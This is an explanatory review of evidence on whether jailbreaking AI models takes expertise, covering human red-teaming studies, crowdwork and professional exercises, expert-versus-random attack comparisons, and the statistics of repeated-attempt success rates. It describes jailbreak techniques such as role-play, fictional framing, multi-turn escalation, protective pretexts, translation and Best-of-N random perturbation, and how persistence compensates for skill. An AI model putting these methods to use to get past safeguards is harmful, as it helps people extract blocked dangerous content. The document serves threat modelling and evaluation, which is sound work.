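# Does Jailbreaking an AI Model Take an Expert? Evidence from Human Red Teaming

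## What jailbreaking skill is and how success is counted

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help or content that its safeguards should block. Developers' safeguards against misuse include training the model to decline certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring user accounts. People have looked for ways past these safeguards since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some for fun, some for money, and some presumably to cause harm. Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The term comes from war games in which a red team plays the enemy.

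How much skill a jailbreak takes matters to anyone writing a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what skills and resources, and to what end. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model that covers only sophisticated attackers leaves out most people, which is a mistake if an ordinary person can jailbreak an AI system in an evening.

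At the 2024 DEF CON, the yearly hacking convention in Las Vegas, organisers invited participants to find faults in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model enforced safeguards that should have stopped OLMo from giving legal advice. One participant got past them with a harmless jailbreak, posing as a lawyer and asking for a summary of a Nevada bill on AI and food hygiene. No such bill exists, but OLMo summarised it and supplied a bill number. The participant won the grand prize for best single submission and described the jailbreak for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The judges wanted 20 different prompts that produced the same failure, rather than a single odd answer. The extreme version of a repeatable method is a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests with little change.

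### Prompt injection is a different attack

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about both, complains. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model then acts against its own user or operator. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the jailbreaker is usually the user, whereas injection exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Usage is still unsettled, since that paper also counts it as prompt injection when a user types something that overrides the operator's instructions, while *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) reserves the term for instructions from outside sources.

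Confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking matters because several large competitions tested injection. In HackAPrompt, a global contest whose results appeared in 2023, players almost always had to make a model print one fixed, silly phrase. Developers do not train models to refuse that phrase, so players had to beat only the organisers' instructions and filters. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), a study of practising red teamers, raises the possibility that this artificial goal shaped the players' strategies. Sander Schulhoff, who led the paper on the contest, later wrote in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* that a discussion with other practitioners had changed his mind about the two terms. Contests of this kind are good evidence on how people search for an input that works and how much players differ, but weaker evidence on how hard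 it is to get dangerous help from a model trained to refuse it.

### Who turns up to attack

Most evidence about human attackers comes from paid crowdwork, open competitions, bug bounties and contracted experts. Crowdwork recruits people from online task platforms, often gives them less than an hour, and requires no background in security. Competitions offer prizes and admit anyone who registers, so they attract hobbyists and professionals who already enjoy this sort of puzzle. Bug bounties pay outsiders only for each qualifying weakness they report, which puts off people who don't expect to find one. Contracted experts come by invitation, for their knowledge of attacking systems or of a field such as medicine. This last group now includes people who do the work as a job. The 17 interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming in China, included both in-house and outsourced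 red teamers.

None of these groups is a sample of the public, and the studies are often vague about who took part. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 of which used human attackers. It sorts participants into expert red teamers, domain experts, crowdworkers and the general public, but only 15 of the 38 works appear in any of those categories.

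The labels can also mislead. The review uses the label "domain expert" for an exercise described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), in which the AI company Anthropic invited 405 people to attack one of its defences. But on the form, applicants rated their own experience of jailbreaking (new to it, part-time or hobbyist, or full-time bug-bounty hunter), which is different from expertise in a harmful field.

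The groups also get different instructions. Crowdworkers in one early exercise were told to make the AI behave badly, while professionals in a recent one received rules of engagement like those for a security test. Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of wording by changing only the instructions across 22,500 simulated attacks. Success rates were higher when the instructions gave examples of harm and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. An AI model carried out these attacks, so the size of the effect may not hold for people. Still, a difference in success rates between two exercises may come from the instructions rather than the participants.

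### Three kinds of expertise, and persistence

"Expert" can mean at least three things in this literature. Jailbreaking skill is knowledge of how models and safeguards fail, and practice in exploiting those failures. General training in security or machine learning is the kind of background a penetration tester has, someone companies hire to break into their own systems. Subject knowledge is knowledge of the field a harmful request concerns, such as biology or computer intrusion. A person can have any one of these without the other two.

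The DEF CON winner's account shows that subject knowledge helps in checking a model's answers. The winner first looked up common legal fallacies and got OLMo to agree with them. This worked, but the winner had to read every answer closely to check that the model had really got the law wrong. Asking about invented bills removed the need to check, since any summary of a bill that does not exist must be false. The winner credited the prize to understanding what the contest required, a general sense of what language models do, and "risk awareness", meaning a feel for which failures would hurt someone. Even so, the winner concluded that safety testing needs subject experts. The trick with invented bills also works only for a tester, because someone who wants instructions that work in the real world has to be able to tell a true answer from a false one.

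Persistence, the number of attempts or hours an attacker is willing to spend, can look like expertise but is different from it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. They sent each request undisguised 50 times, at a setting that makes the answers more random, and for 83 per cent of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods compared in an earlier study reached 88 per cent. The two figures come from different judges, the model is old, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 requests were barely harmful to begin with. Still, a good part of the success that the earlier study attributed to technique may have come from repetition.

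### What practised red teamers say they know

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old. They began with those most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. Eight of the 28 held doctorates. Two had stopped at high school, one had dropped out of community college, and one described their education as "self-taught". Their jobs included penetration tester, machine learning engineer, game designer, artist, and inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

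Most participants in Inie and colleagues' study had no system for tracking what they tried. They attributed their success to intuition and experience, and one spoke of "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Another rejected the word "toolbox", because people know what a tool does, and preferred to think of a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. Inie and colleagues call this an alchemist mindset. Apart from the professionals, most participants estimated that a single attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

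From the interviews, the researchers identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques, which suggests that jailbreaking is more systematic than the talk of magic implies. Some rest on technical knowledge, such as how a model splits text into the units it processes. Others, such as role-play, fiction and gradual escalation, require little beyond a command of language. Later lists are similar. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) draws on attacks from a red-teaming challenge to identify seven families, including fictional scenarios, persuasion and encoding. People can pass on techniques they can write down, and the interviewees did so constantly. Even the professionals among them went to Twitter when they needed to build a new set of tools.

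Particular prompts soon stopped working, however, because developers read the same posts and fixed the weaknesses. A prompt that worked on one model also did not always transfer to another. The broader strategies lasted longer. When a borrowed prompt stops working, a person who understands why it worked can write a new one. That is probably the best argument in these interviews for treating jailbreaking skill as real rather than as luck.

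The sample cannot show how much difference the skill makes, because the researchers chose people for their visibility and so included no beginners and nobody who tried for a week and gave up. It does show that a person could become a recognised jailbreaker in early 2023 without formal training in computing. It is less clear whether that is still true. All 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had a computer science background, and 15 were PhD students, but that study recruited through published datasets and code repositories, a method that tends to find PhD students.

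### Counting success

Studies of jailbreaking usually report an "attack success rate", but Chouldechova and colleagues show that the phrase covers quantities that should not be compared with one another. It helps to distinguish three measures.

The per-attempt success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The solve rate is the share of people who succeed at least once, however many attempts they make. When there are several tasks, it is the share of person-task pairs with at least one success. Time to first success is the time from starting a task to the first successful attempt.

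Two hypothetical attackers, Ada and Ben, work through the same ten forbidden requests. Ada spends half an hour on each attempt, while Ben tries a new variation every three minutes. On eight of the requests, Ada succeeds on her second attempt and Ben on his twentieth. They give up on the other two, Ada after two attempts and Ben after twenty.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in total | 20 | 200 |
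| Requests solved | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Per-attempt success rate | 40% | 4% |
| Solve rate | 80% | 80% |
| Time to first success on a solved request | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

Ada and Ben have the same solve rate and take the same amount of time, but Ada's success rate per attempt is ten times Ben's. Which measure matters depends on the defence. If the developer cuts people off after five attempts at a request, Ada still solves eight requests and Ben solves none.

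It is just as easy to mistake persistence for skill. Suppose every attempt by Ada or Ben has the same 5 per cent chance of working. The probability of at least one success in *K* attempts, each with chance *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If Ada stops after 10 attempts at a request, her chance of solving it is about 40 per cent. If Ben makes 60 attempts, his is about 95 per cent. A study that published only solve rates would make Ben look far more skilled, although he only made more attempts. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true of people. They learn as they go, and some requests may be beyond them however long they try.

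Published research has made this sort of comparison. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, the inventors of an automated attack reported that it succeeded on 89 per cent of requests, compared with 31 per cent for a rival method. Their method could pick the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the rival got only one answer. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two percentages are therefore very weak evidence of which method is better.

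Averaging time to first success over only the people who succeed makes a hard target look easier than it is, because those who never succeed have no time to include.

All three measures also depend on whoever decides what a success is. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that the judge passes by mistake. A judge with a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 30 per cent turns a true rate of 50 per cent into a measured 60. In a contest with a fixed target phrase a computer can check the answer and the problem hardly arises. With a request for dangerous instructions it is serious, since a fluent and wrong answer can get past any judge who does not know the subject.

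## Whether experts beat novices in direct comparisons

Few researchers have given beginners and experienced people the same forbidden request and compared the results, though this is the most direct way to find out how much jailbreaking skill matters. In the clearest attempt, *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, all of whom had used ChatGPT before. Each person rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers called those who answered 5 or less novices and the rest experts, and balanced the sample with 46 in each group. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to write or improve their prompts, and the other half had to work without AI help, which made four groups of 23.

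Every participant was asked to get GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to help create a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The idea came from the arrest of a man in China who had allegedly used ChatGPT to spread fake news. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but gave no examples, to avoid influencing what people came up with. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop at any time, and each received a $15 gift card.

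Human annotators then scored each of the model's answers 0 for a refusal, 1 for an answer with nothing useful, 2 for a general answer and 3 for a detailed one. Each participant's results were their highest single score and the sum of all their scores.

The experts were more likely than the novices to reach a best score of 2 or 3, and their totals were generally higher. Some novices finished with a best score of 0, which means the model refused all their attempts.

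According to the paper's abstract, users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs". That could be true even if experts succeeded more often, since many novices could still succeed. But the researchers asked people about their knowledge of jailbreaking, not of language models in general, so the study can't support a claim about general LLM expertise.

### The paper does not test the effect of expertise

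Yu and colleagues chart the gap between experts and novices but do not test whether it could be due to chance. The only statistical test in their user study compares the best scores of people who could use ChatGPT with those of people who could not (*t* = −1.4373, *p* = 0.1159). Here *t* is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if AI help had no effect. Because the test did not compare experts with novices, its result is not evidence that expertise made no difference.

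The two numbers are also inconsistent, because a *t* of 1.44 with 92 people gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.15. Neither the reported *p* nor this one is below the researchers' threshold of 0.1, so the effect of AI help is still not significant. But this is only weak evidence that AI help has no effect. With 46 people in each group, a *t* of 1.44 corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, and a study this small would miss a real difference of that size more than half the time.

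The study had a two-by-two design with prior knowledge as one factor, so the researchers could have used the same data to test the effect of expertise and whether AI help benefited experts more than novices. Instead, they argue that the groups differed clearly in approach and success, so the self-ratings must have reflected a real difference. That is a fair argument that a difference exists, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is.

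### What novices and experts tried

The records of what people typed are more informative than the scores. Of the 46 novices, 39 tried simply asking for the fake news story, compared with 11 of the experts. All of these requests failed. Then 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too.

So the experts differed from the novices partly in knowing beforehand that a plain request would not work, which anyone can learn from a single refusal. The failed requests did not lower the novices' scores in this study, since a refusal adds zero to the total and leaves the best score unchanged.

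Most experts imitated jailbreaks they already knew, sometimes reusing the same stock phrases and names for imaginary AI characters. The paper gives the number as 41, or 95.3 per cent, which is an error because 41 of 46 is 89 per cent (95.3 per cent would fit a group of 43). With either figure, expertise in this study seems to have been largely familiarity with published prompts.

Novices came up with some of the same strategies independently. Yu and colleagues also thought the novices' prompts were more varied, possibly because novices had not absorbed the standard examples, but they did not measure this. Some novices presented the request as a way to protect someone from harm. The researchers had not seen this approach before, although they had already collected 448 published jailbreak prompts and sorted them into ten patterns. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer, but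 the paper does not report how many people did. Still, these results suggest that people can find a technique that works without knowing the existing ones.

AI help did not always make up for a lack of knowledge. Nine of the 46 people who could use ChatGPT as an assistant asked it directly to write the jailbreak, and it refused. Those who did better asked it for a harmless-looking part of the jailbreak, such as a plausible excuse, or had it reword a prompt they had written. Yu and colleagues thought that working with an AI this way took more knowledge than most unaided approaches. If so, AI help in 2023 may have favoured people who were already good at jailbreaking, but the only evidence for this is the researchers' untested impression.

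### An easy request and a weak target

Several features of the study limit what it can show about skill, and they don't all push in the same direction.

The self-ratings probably make the difference look smaller than it is. Someone who answered 5 counted as a novice and someone who answered 6 as an expert, though both may have known the same amount. The researchers acknowledge that few participants rated themselves 8 or above, so the experts were mostly people who thought they knew a fair amount about jailbreaking. Professional red teamers might have beaten the novices by more.

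Letting participants stop at any time may have had the opposite effect. People who consider themselves good at something often keep at it longer, and extra attempts raise both results, especially the total, whatever a person's skill. Someone who gets ten general answers scores 20, while someone who gets a detailed answer on the first attempt and then stops scores 3.

The task was also easy, by the paper's measurements. In another part of the study, Yu and colleagues combined published jailbreak prompts with requests from six categories and sent them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Misinformation, the category that covers fake news, was the easiest to obtain with every type of prompt. Between 31 and 40 per cent of answers to misinformation requests were not outright refusals, compared with between 4 and 16 per cent for explicit content. GPT-4 resisted better than the other two models.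 The user study therefore used the easiest category of request and one of the two less resistant models.

An automated follow-up supports the same conclusion. The researchers took 766 prompts that had failed in the user study and had an AI model rewrite each one up to 100 times. Of these, 729 (95 per cent) eventually produced fake news. If repeated rewriting can make that many failed prompts work, exceptional skill is unlikely to make much visible difference.

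Participants had to put each query in a separate conversation so that earlier exchanges would not influence later ones. This rule may have held back the experts in particular, because it prevented them from leading a model towards a forbidden answer over several messages, a standard technique among experienced red teamers. One participant suggested the technique in the survey afterwards. When the researchers tried it briefly, the model stopped cooperating halfway.

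The study therefore gives good evidence that ordinary ChatGPT users could jailbreak GPT-3.5 into writing a fake news story, and some evidence that people with more knowledge did better. Any estimate of how much better would be a guess. GPT-3.5 is also a poor guide to models released in 2026.

### Differences within a crowd

A much larger set of attacks comes from crowdworkers, but it has no expert group for comparison. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its models between November 2021 and June 2022. All but 17 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform for small online tasks. They made 38,961 attacks.

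In each attack, a worker chose a harmful topic and talked with a model about it, usually for up to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated their own success from 0 to 4. The models came in three sizes and four types, from a language model with almost no safety measures to one trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The software assigned models at random, and workers did not know which one they had. By their own account, the workers succeeded about 35 per cent of the time.

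About 50 of the workers made about 80 per cent of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Nobody selected the workers for jailbreaking skill, but most of the attacks came from people who had a lot of practice by the end, so it would be misleading to call this a dataset of novices.

Ganguli and colleagues wanted to know whether differences between workers had distorted their comparison of the models. They used a linear mixed model, a standard method for data in which the same people appear many times. For attack *i* by worker *j*, it has roughly this form:

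success*ᵢⱼ* = average + *uⱼ* + *b* × intent*ᵢⱼ* + *c* × platform*ⱼ* + effects of the AI model's size and type + error*ᵢⱼ*

The quantity of interest is the worker's random intercept, *uⱼ*, which estimates how much more or less successful a worker is than average, after adjusting for which AI models they faced, how harmful their stated plan was, and which platform they used. The method keeps estimates based on few attacks close to the average, because a worker who succeeds five times out of five may have been lucky. A worker who does equally well over 500 attacks gets an estimate much further from the average.

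Some workers were clearly and consistently more effective than others, although Anthropic had hired them without any test of skill. This suggests that "laypeople" is too crude a category, because whether they can jailbreak a model may depend heavily on which laypeople try.

The estimates do not show why the workers differed. A random intercept captures anything stable about a worker, including persistence within a conversation or a habit of choosing topics on which the models were weak. The control for each plan's harmfulness is also rough, because it relies on a scoring model that Anthropic trained on AI answers rather than on people's plans. The formula has no term for practice, so it cannot separate workers who started out good from those who improved. The workers were anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether education or any other personal characteristic mattered.

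High output did not prove skill. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some produced many attacks with very little thought by reusing a simple template for requesting insults and filling in a different group and letter each time.

### Raters often disagree about success

To find out how far people agree on what counts as a success, Ganguli and colleagues took 1,000 of the attacks and had three other crowdworkers rate each one on the same scale from 0 to 4. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

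κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Across the three reviewers and the person who had made the attack, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure (anything lower). If successes and failures were equally common, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters gave the same verdict about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

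Agreement rose slightly further, to 0.55, when the researchers left out the attackers' own ratings, which suggests that people judge their own attacks somewhat differently than outsiders do. This could bias comparisons that rely on self-reports, because experienced attackers may be stricter or more generous than novices about what counts as a success.

Later work has made judgements more consistent by spelling out the criteria, but the choice of criteria can greatly change the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0 per cent when a program looked for certain words in the answer, but 2.7 per cent when an AI model judged the same kind of attack by a stricter scoring guide. If the novices in a study mostly obtain vague answers and the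 experts mostly obtain detailed ones, a lenient judge could score the two groups equally.

### The attacks the crowd missed

Ganguli and colleagues make one informal comparison between Anthropic's staff and the crowdworkers. The staff also attacked the models, and they found a type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. They asked the model trained with human feedback to play a malevolent character, and it produced harmful and offensive answers. The attack took advantage of the model's training to be helpful. The crowdworkers also did not try to get harmful computer code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on code.

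This result doesn't show that insiders can find attacks that a crowd of 324 people cannot, because Ganguli and colleagues don't report how many staff took part or how long they spent. The crowd also had fewer chances to discover this attack than its total of 38,961 attacks suggests, since only 7,871 of them, about a fifth, were on models trained with human feedback. The missing code may be due to the instructions, which suggested some topics but never mentioned programming. The researchers thought that domain experts might have tried it.

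Any advantage the staff had did not last, because role-play, a technique only insiders had found in 2022, was common knowledge about a year later. Of the 448 published jailbreaks that Yu and colleagues collected in 2023, 141 relied mainly on role-play, and another 218 used the closely related idea of asking the model to imitate a different AI system. By then, even some self-described novices were inventing role-play attacks without having seen an example.

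### Professionals without a comparison group

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of skilled human attackers, included no novices. Its attackers were experienced red teamers working with Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers. Nearly all had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. They attacked four experimental defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, with 240 harmful requests. Up to three people attempted each request separately, with 30 minutes each, and other reviewers and an AI model checked their successes.

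The professionals got past one of these defences, CYGNET, on 70.4 per cent of the requests, although no automated attack had succeeded in its developers' own tests. On the other three defences, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated methods combined. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and 92 per cent needed more than one message.

This result shows that skilled people could beat the automated attacks of 2024, at least when they had a whole conversation to work with, but not that their skill was necessary. Nobody gave a group of students the same requests and the same 30 minutes, so we don't know whether they would have solved 10 per cent of the requests or 60 per cent.

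Comparing these results with those of Anthropic's crowdworkers would not solve the problem. The crowdworkers' 35 per cent is the share of attempts they reported as successful, while the professionals' 70 per cent is the share of requests solved when up to three people tried each one. The models and requests also differed. Feffer and colleagues found that time limits in published exercises range from thirty minutes to two weeks, which alone could account for large differences in success.

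Li and colleagues came closest to testing expertise with their biology questions. They used 43 questions about potentially dangerous biological knowledge and a model from which developers had tried to remove that knowledge. The red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and found it hard to succeed within 30 minutes. Li and colleagues removed the time limit and let the red teamers choose which questions to attempt. Over a total of 240 hours of work, the red teamers still succeeded less often than on the other requests, but more often than the automated methods did.

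The researchers hypothesize that attackers may need experience in the field to recover highly technical knowledge. Alternatively, this defence may be harder for anyone to undo because it was meant to erase the knowledge, whereas the other defences mostly trained a model to withhold it. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required a group of biologists to attack the same model.

### Comparisons on current models

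No published study appears to compare human experts with human novices on a current model under controlled conditions. Large public exercises have not filled this gap. In late 2024, for example, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming challenge focused on Asia-Pacific. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) presents it as a model for other governments. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), the challenge covered ten languages and nine countries and tested for cultural bias. Knowledge of local languages and stereotypes matters a great deal for finding bias, but we can infer little from that about who could get dangerous technical help.

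The nearest thing to an expert-novice comparison on current models uses randomly generated attacks in place of a novice's. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for the safety organisation FAR.AI in June and July 2026. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. One experienced red-teamer combined these into 500 attacks, choosing blocks that tend to work in practice, and a program combined them at random into another 1,000. The researchers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or computer intrusion.

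| Model | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 385 (77%) | 63 (6.3%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 231 (46%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An attack chosen by the expert was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak on one of the two weaker models, and about 26 times as likely on the other. Judging errors are unlikely to explain this, because when the researchers checked their automated judges against human labels, the judges had counted only 2.3 per cent of failures as successes.

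This is the strongest evidence so far that jailbreaking skill still matters on some recent models, but it concerns a narrow part of that skill. The expert was better at choosing from a fixed set of techniques, especially at leaving out those that did little or made an attack worse. The expert's attacks and the random ones worked best on the same combinations of model and field. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but did not uncover new kinds of weakness.

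A human novice might do better or worse than the program. Novices can change their approach after a refusal, which the random attacks could not do, but they would not start with 67 techniques that specialists had already collected and adapted. The experiment also used only one expert, who may not be typical and who had to specify every attack in advance instead of responding to the model's answers. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the experiment cannot show whether an expert who was free to adapt would have an advantage on those models.

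## How far persistence makes up for lack of skill

An attacker who is bad at choosing attacks can compensate by trying more of them. In the FAR.AI tests, someone drawing random attacks from the same pool would need about 23 of them on Grok 4.5, and about 34 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to have as good a chance of a universal jailbreak as the expert had with one. The value of the expert's skill therefore depends on how easily an attacker can make another 20 or 30 attempts.

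### The exchange rate between skill and attempts

The formula used earlier for Ada and Ben comes from multiplying the chances of failure. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so the chance of success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Solving for *n* gives the number of attempts an attacker needs for a chance *q* of success:

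*n* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |

An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and an attacker with a 10 per cent chance needs 7. The less skilled attacker can therefore make up for a tenfold lower chance with roughly ten times as many attempts. The same ratio holds for lower chances, because the number of attempts needed is close to 0.69/*p* when *p*, the chance per attempt, is small.

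At one attempt every three minutes, 69 attempts take about three and a half hours, so a beginner with a free evening can match someone ten times as skilled who spends 20 minutes. Matching someone a hundred times as skilled would take nearly 35 hours, which most people would not spend on a whim.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe attackers who adapt or requests that differ in difficulty.

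Persistence helps more than the formula predicts when attackers learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1 per cent chance of success, and each failure teaches them enough to raise it by a tenth of a percentage point. They then need 29 attempts, instead of 69, for an even chance of succeeding at least once. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), an automated attacker that favoured whichever known jailbreaks had worked so far did better than one that chose among them at random. A person can learn more from a refusal than that automated attacker did, because the wording often hints at what caused it.

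Someone who sends almost the same prompt 50 times has made far fewer than 50 independent attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends that researchers check for such repetition by counting how many different answers a series of attempts produced.

The formula is least accurate when some attackers have almost no chance of succeeding. Suppose half the people in a contest have a 2 per cent chance per attempt, and the other half never think of anything that could work. The average chance is 1 per cent, so the formula predicts that half of all contestants will succeed within 69 attempts. The true figure is about 38 per cent, and it can never exceed 50 per cent, however many attempts they make.

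Something similar happens when an attacker cannot break some of the targets. In July 2026 Anthropic published tests of its model Claude Opus 5 against Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer, and 0.54 per cent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance of success, Shade should have broken about nine scenarios. It broke only one, which accounted for all of the roughly 15 successes. In 40 coding scenarios with a similar success rate per attempt, the formula predicts 27 broken scenarios, but Shade broke 13.

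The same flattening appears when researchers report success after different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for strong prompt injections against an earlier Anthropic model. The table compares these figures with the formula.

| Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success predicted from the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
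| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

On a newer benchmark, Anthropic found that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 20.0 per cent within 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 3.1 per cent chance of success, the rate within 15 attempts would be 38 per cent.

A target that withstands every attempt may still be breakable. If each attempt had a 1.5 per cent chance of succeeding, 200 attempts would all fail about one time in 20.

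### Research on repeated sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested persistence with almost no skill. A program took 159 harmful requests, made random surface changes that left the text readable, and sent up to 10,000 versions of each. Nobody had to invent a story or an argument. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models, a single plain request succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time. The program succeeded on 41 per cent of the requests within 100 attempts and 78 per cent within 10,000.

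Most of the benefit came from the first 100 attempts, and increasing the number to 10,000 added only 37 percentage points to the success rate. Hughes and colleagues estimate that a run of 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. Over 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unchanged ones, depending on the model.

Skill still saved a lot of effort. When the researchers combined the random changes with a published jailbreaking technique, they needed 274 attempts per request instead of 6,000 to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with 74 per cent of the requests.

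Hughes and colleagues found that success followed an approximate power law,

−log(success rate) = *a* × *N*^−*b*,

where *N* is the number of attempts per request, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Once the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unbroken. That share shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the number of attempts doubles. Under the simple formula it would shrink by a fixed proportion with every extra attempt, which is much faster.

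*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference. Each request follows the simple formula, but the easy ones succeed early and the remaining attempts go to harder and harder ones. The average therefore improves slowly if the set contains enough very hard requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a method of prediction. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the success rate is then approximately

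1 − *C* × *N*^−α,

where α is smaller the more very hard requests there are, and *C* is a constant. One set of values in their simulations has α = 0.4 and an average chance per attempt of about 9 per cent. With those values, 100 attempts per request break about 74 per cent of the requests and 1,000 break about 89 per cent. If all the requests were equally hard, 100 attempts would break practically all of them. Halving the number of unbroken requests takes nearly six times as many attempts, and halving it again takes six times as many as that.

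Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. They also found that the attack that works better on the first attempt may not work better later. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random changes did worse than a more elaborate method at one attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Testing each attacker with only one attempt can therefore misidentify which is more dangerous. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many published comparisons don't give the attacks equal numbers of attempts.

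Researchers disagree about exactly how success rises with the number of attempts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that growth changes from a power law to a faster, exponential form when an attack pushes the model strongly enough towards unsafe answers. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested small open models with up to 10,000 attempts per request and found no fixed power law. In his mathematical model, the share of requests still unbroken falls faster than a power law as attempts accumulate, and he suggests that the reported exponential phase may come from using too few requests. He also counts requests that never broke as unresolved rather than impossible. The disagreement matters for someone with a budget and a program to automate attempts, but people typing into a chat window will rarely make enough attempts for it to affect them.

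Mistakes by the judge can make persistence look more effective than it is. A judge that wrongly passes 1 per cent of failures has a 63 per cent chance of passing at least one of 100 failed attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 50 harmful requests, repeating each one 100 times without changing the wording. A program that looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while an AI judge with stricter criteria counted half. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by checking apparent successes by hand.

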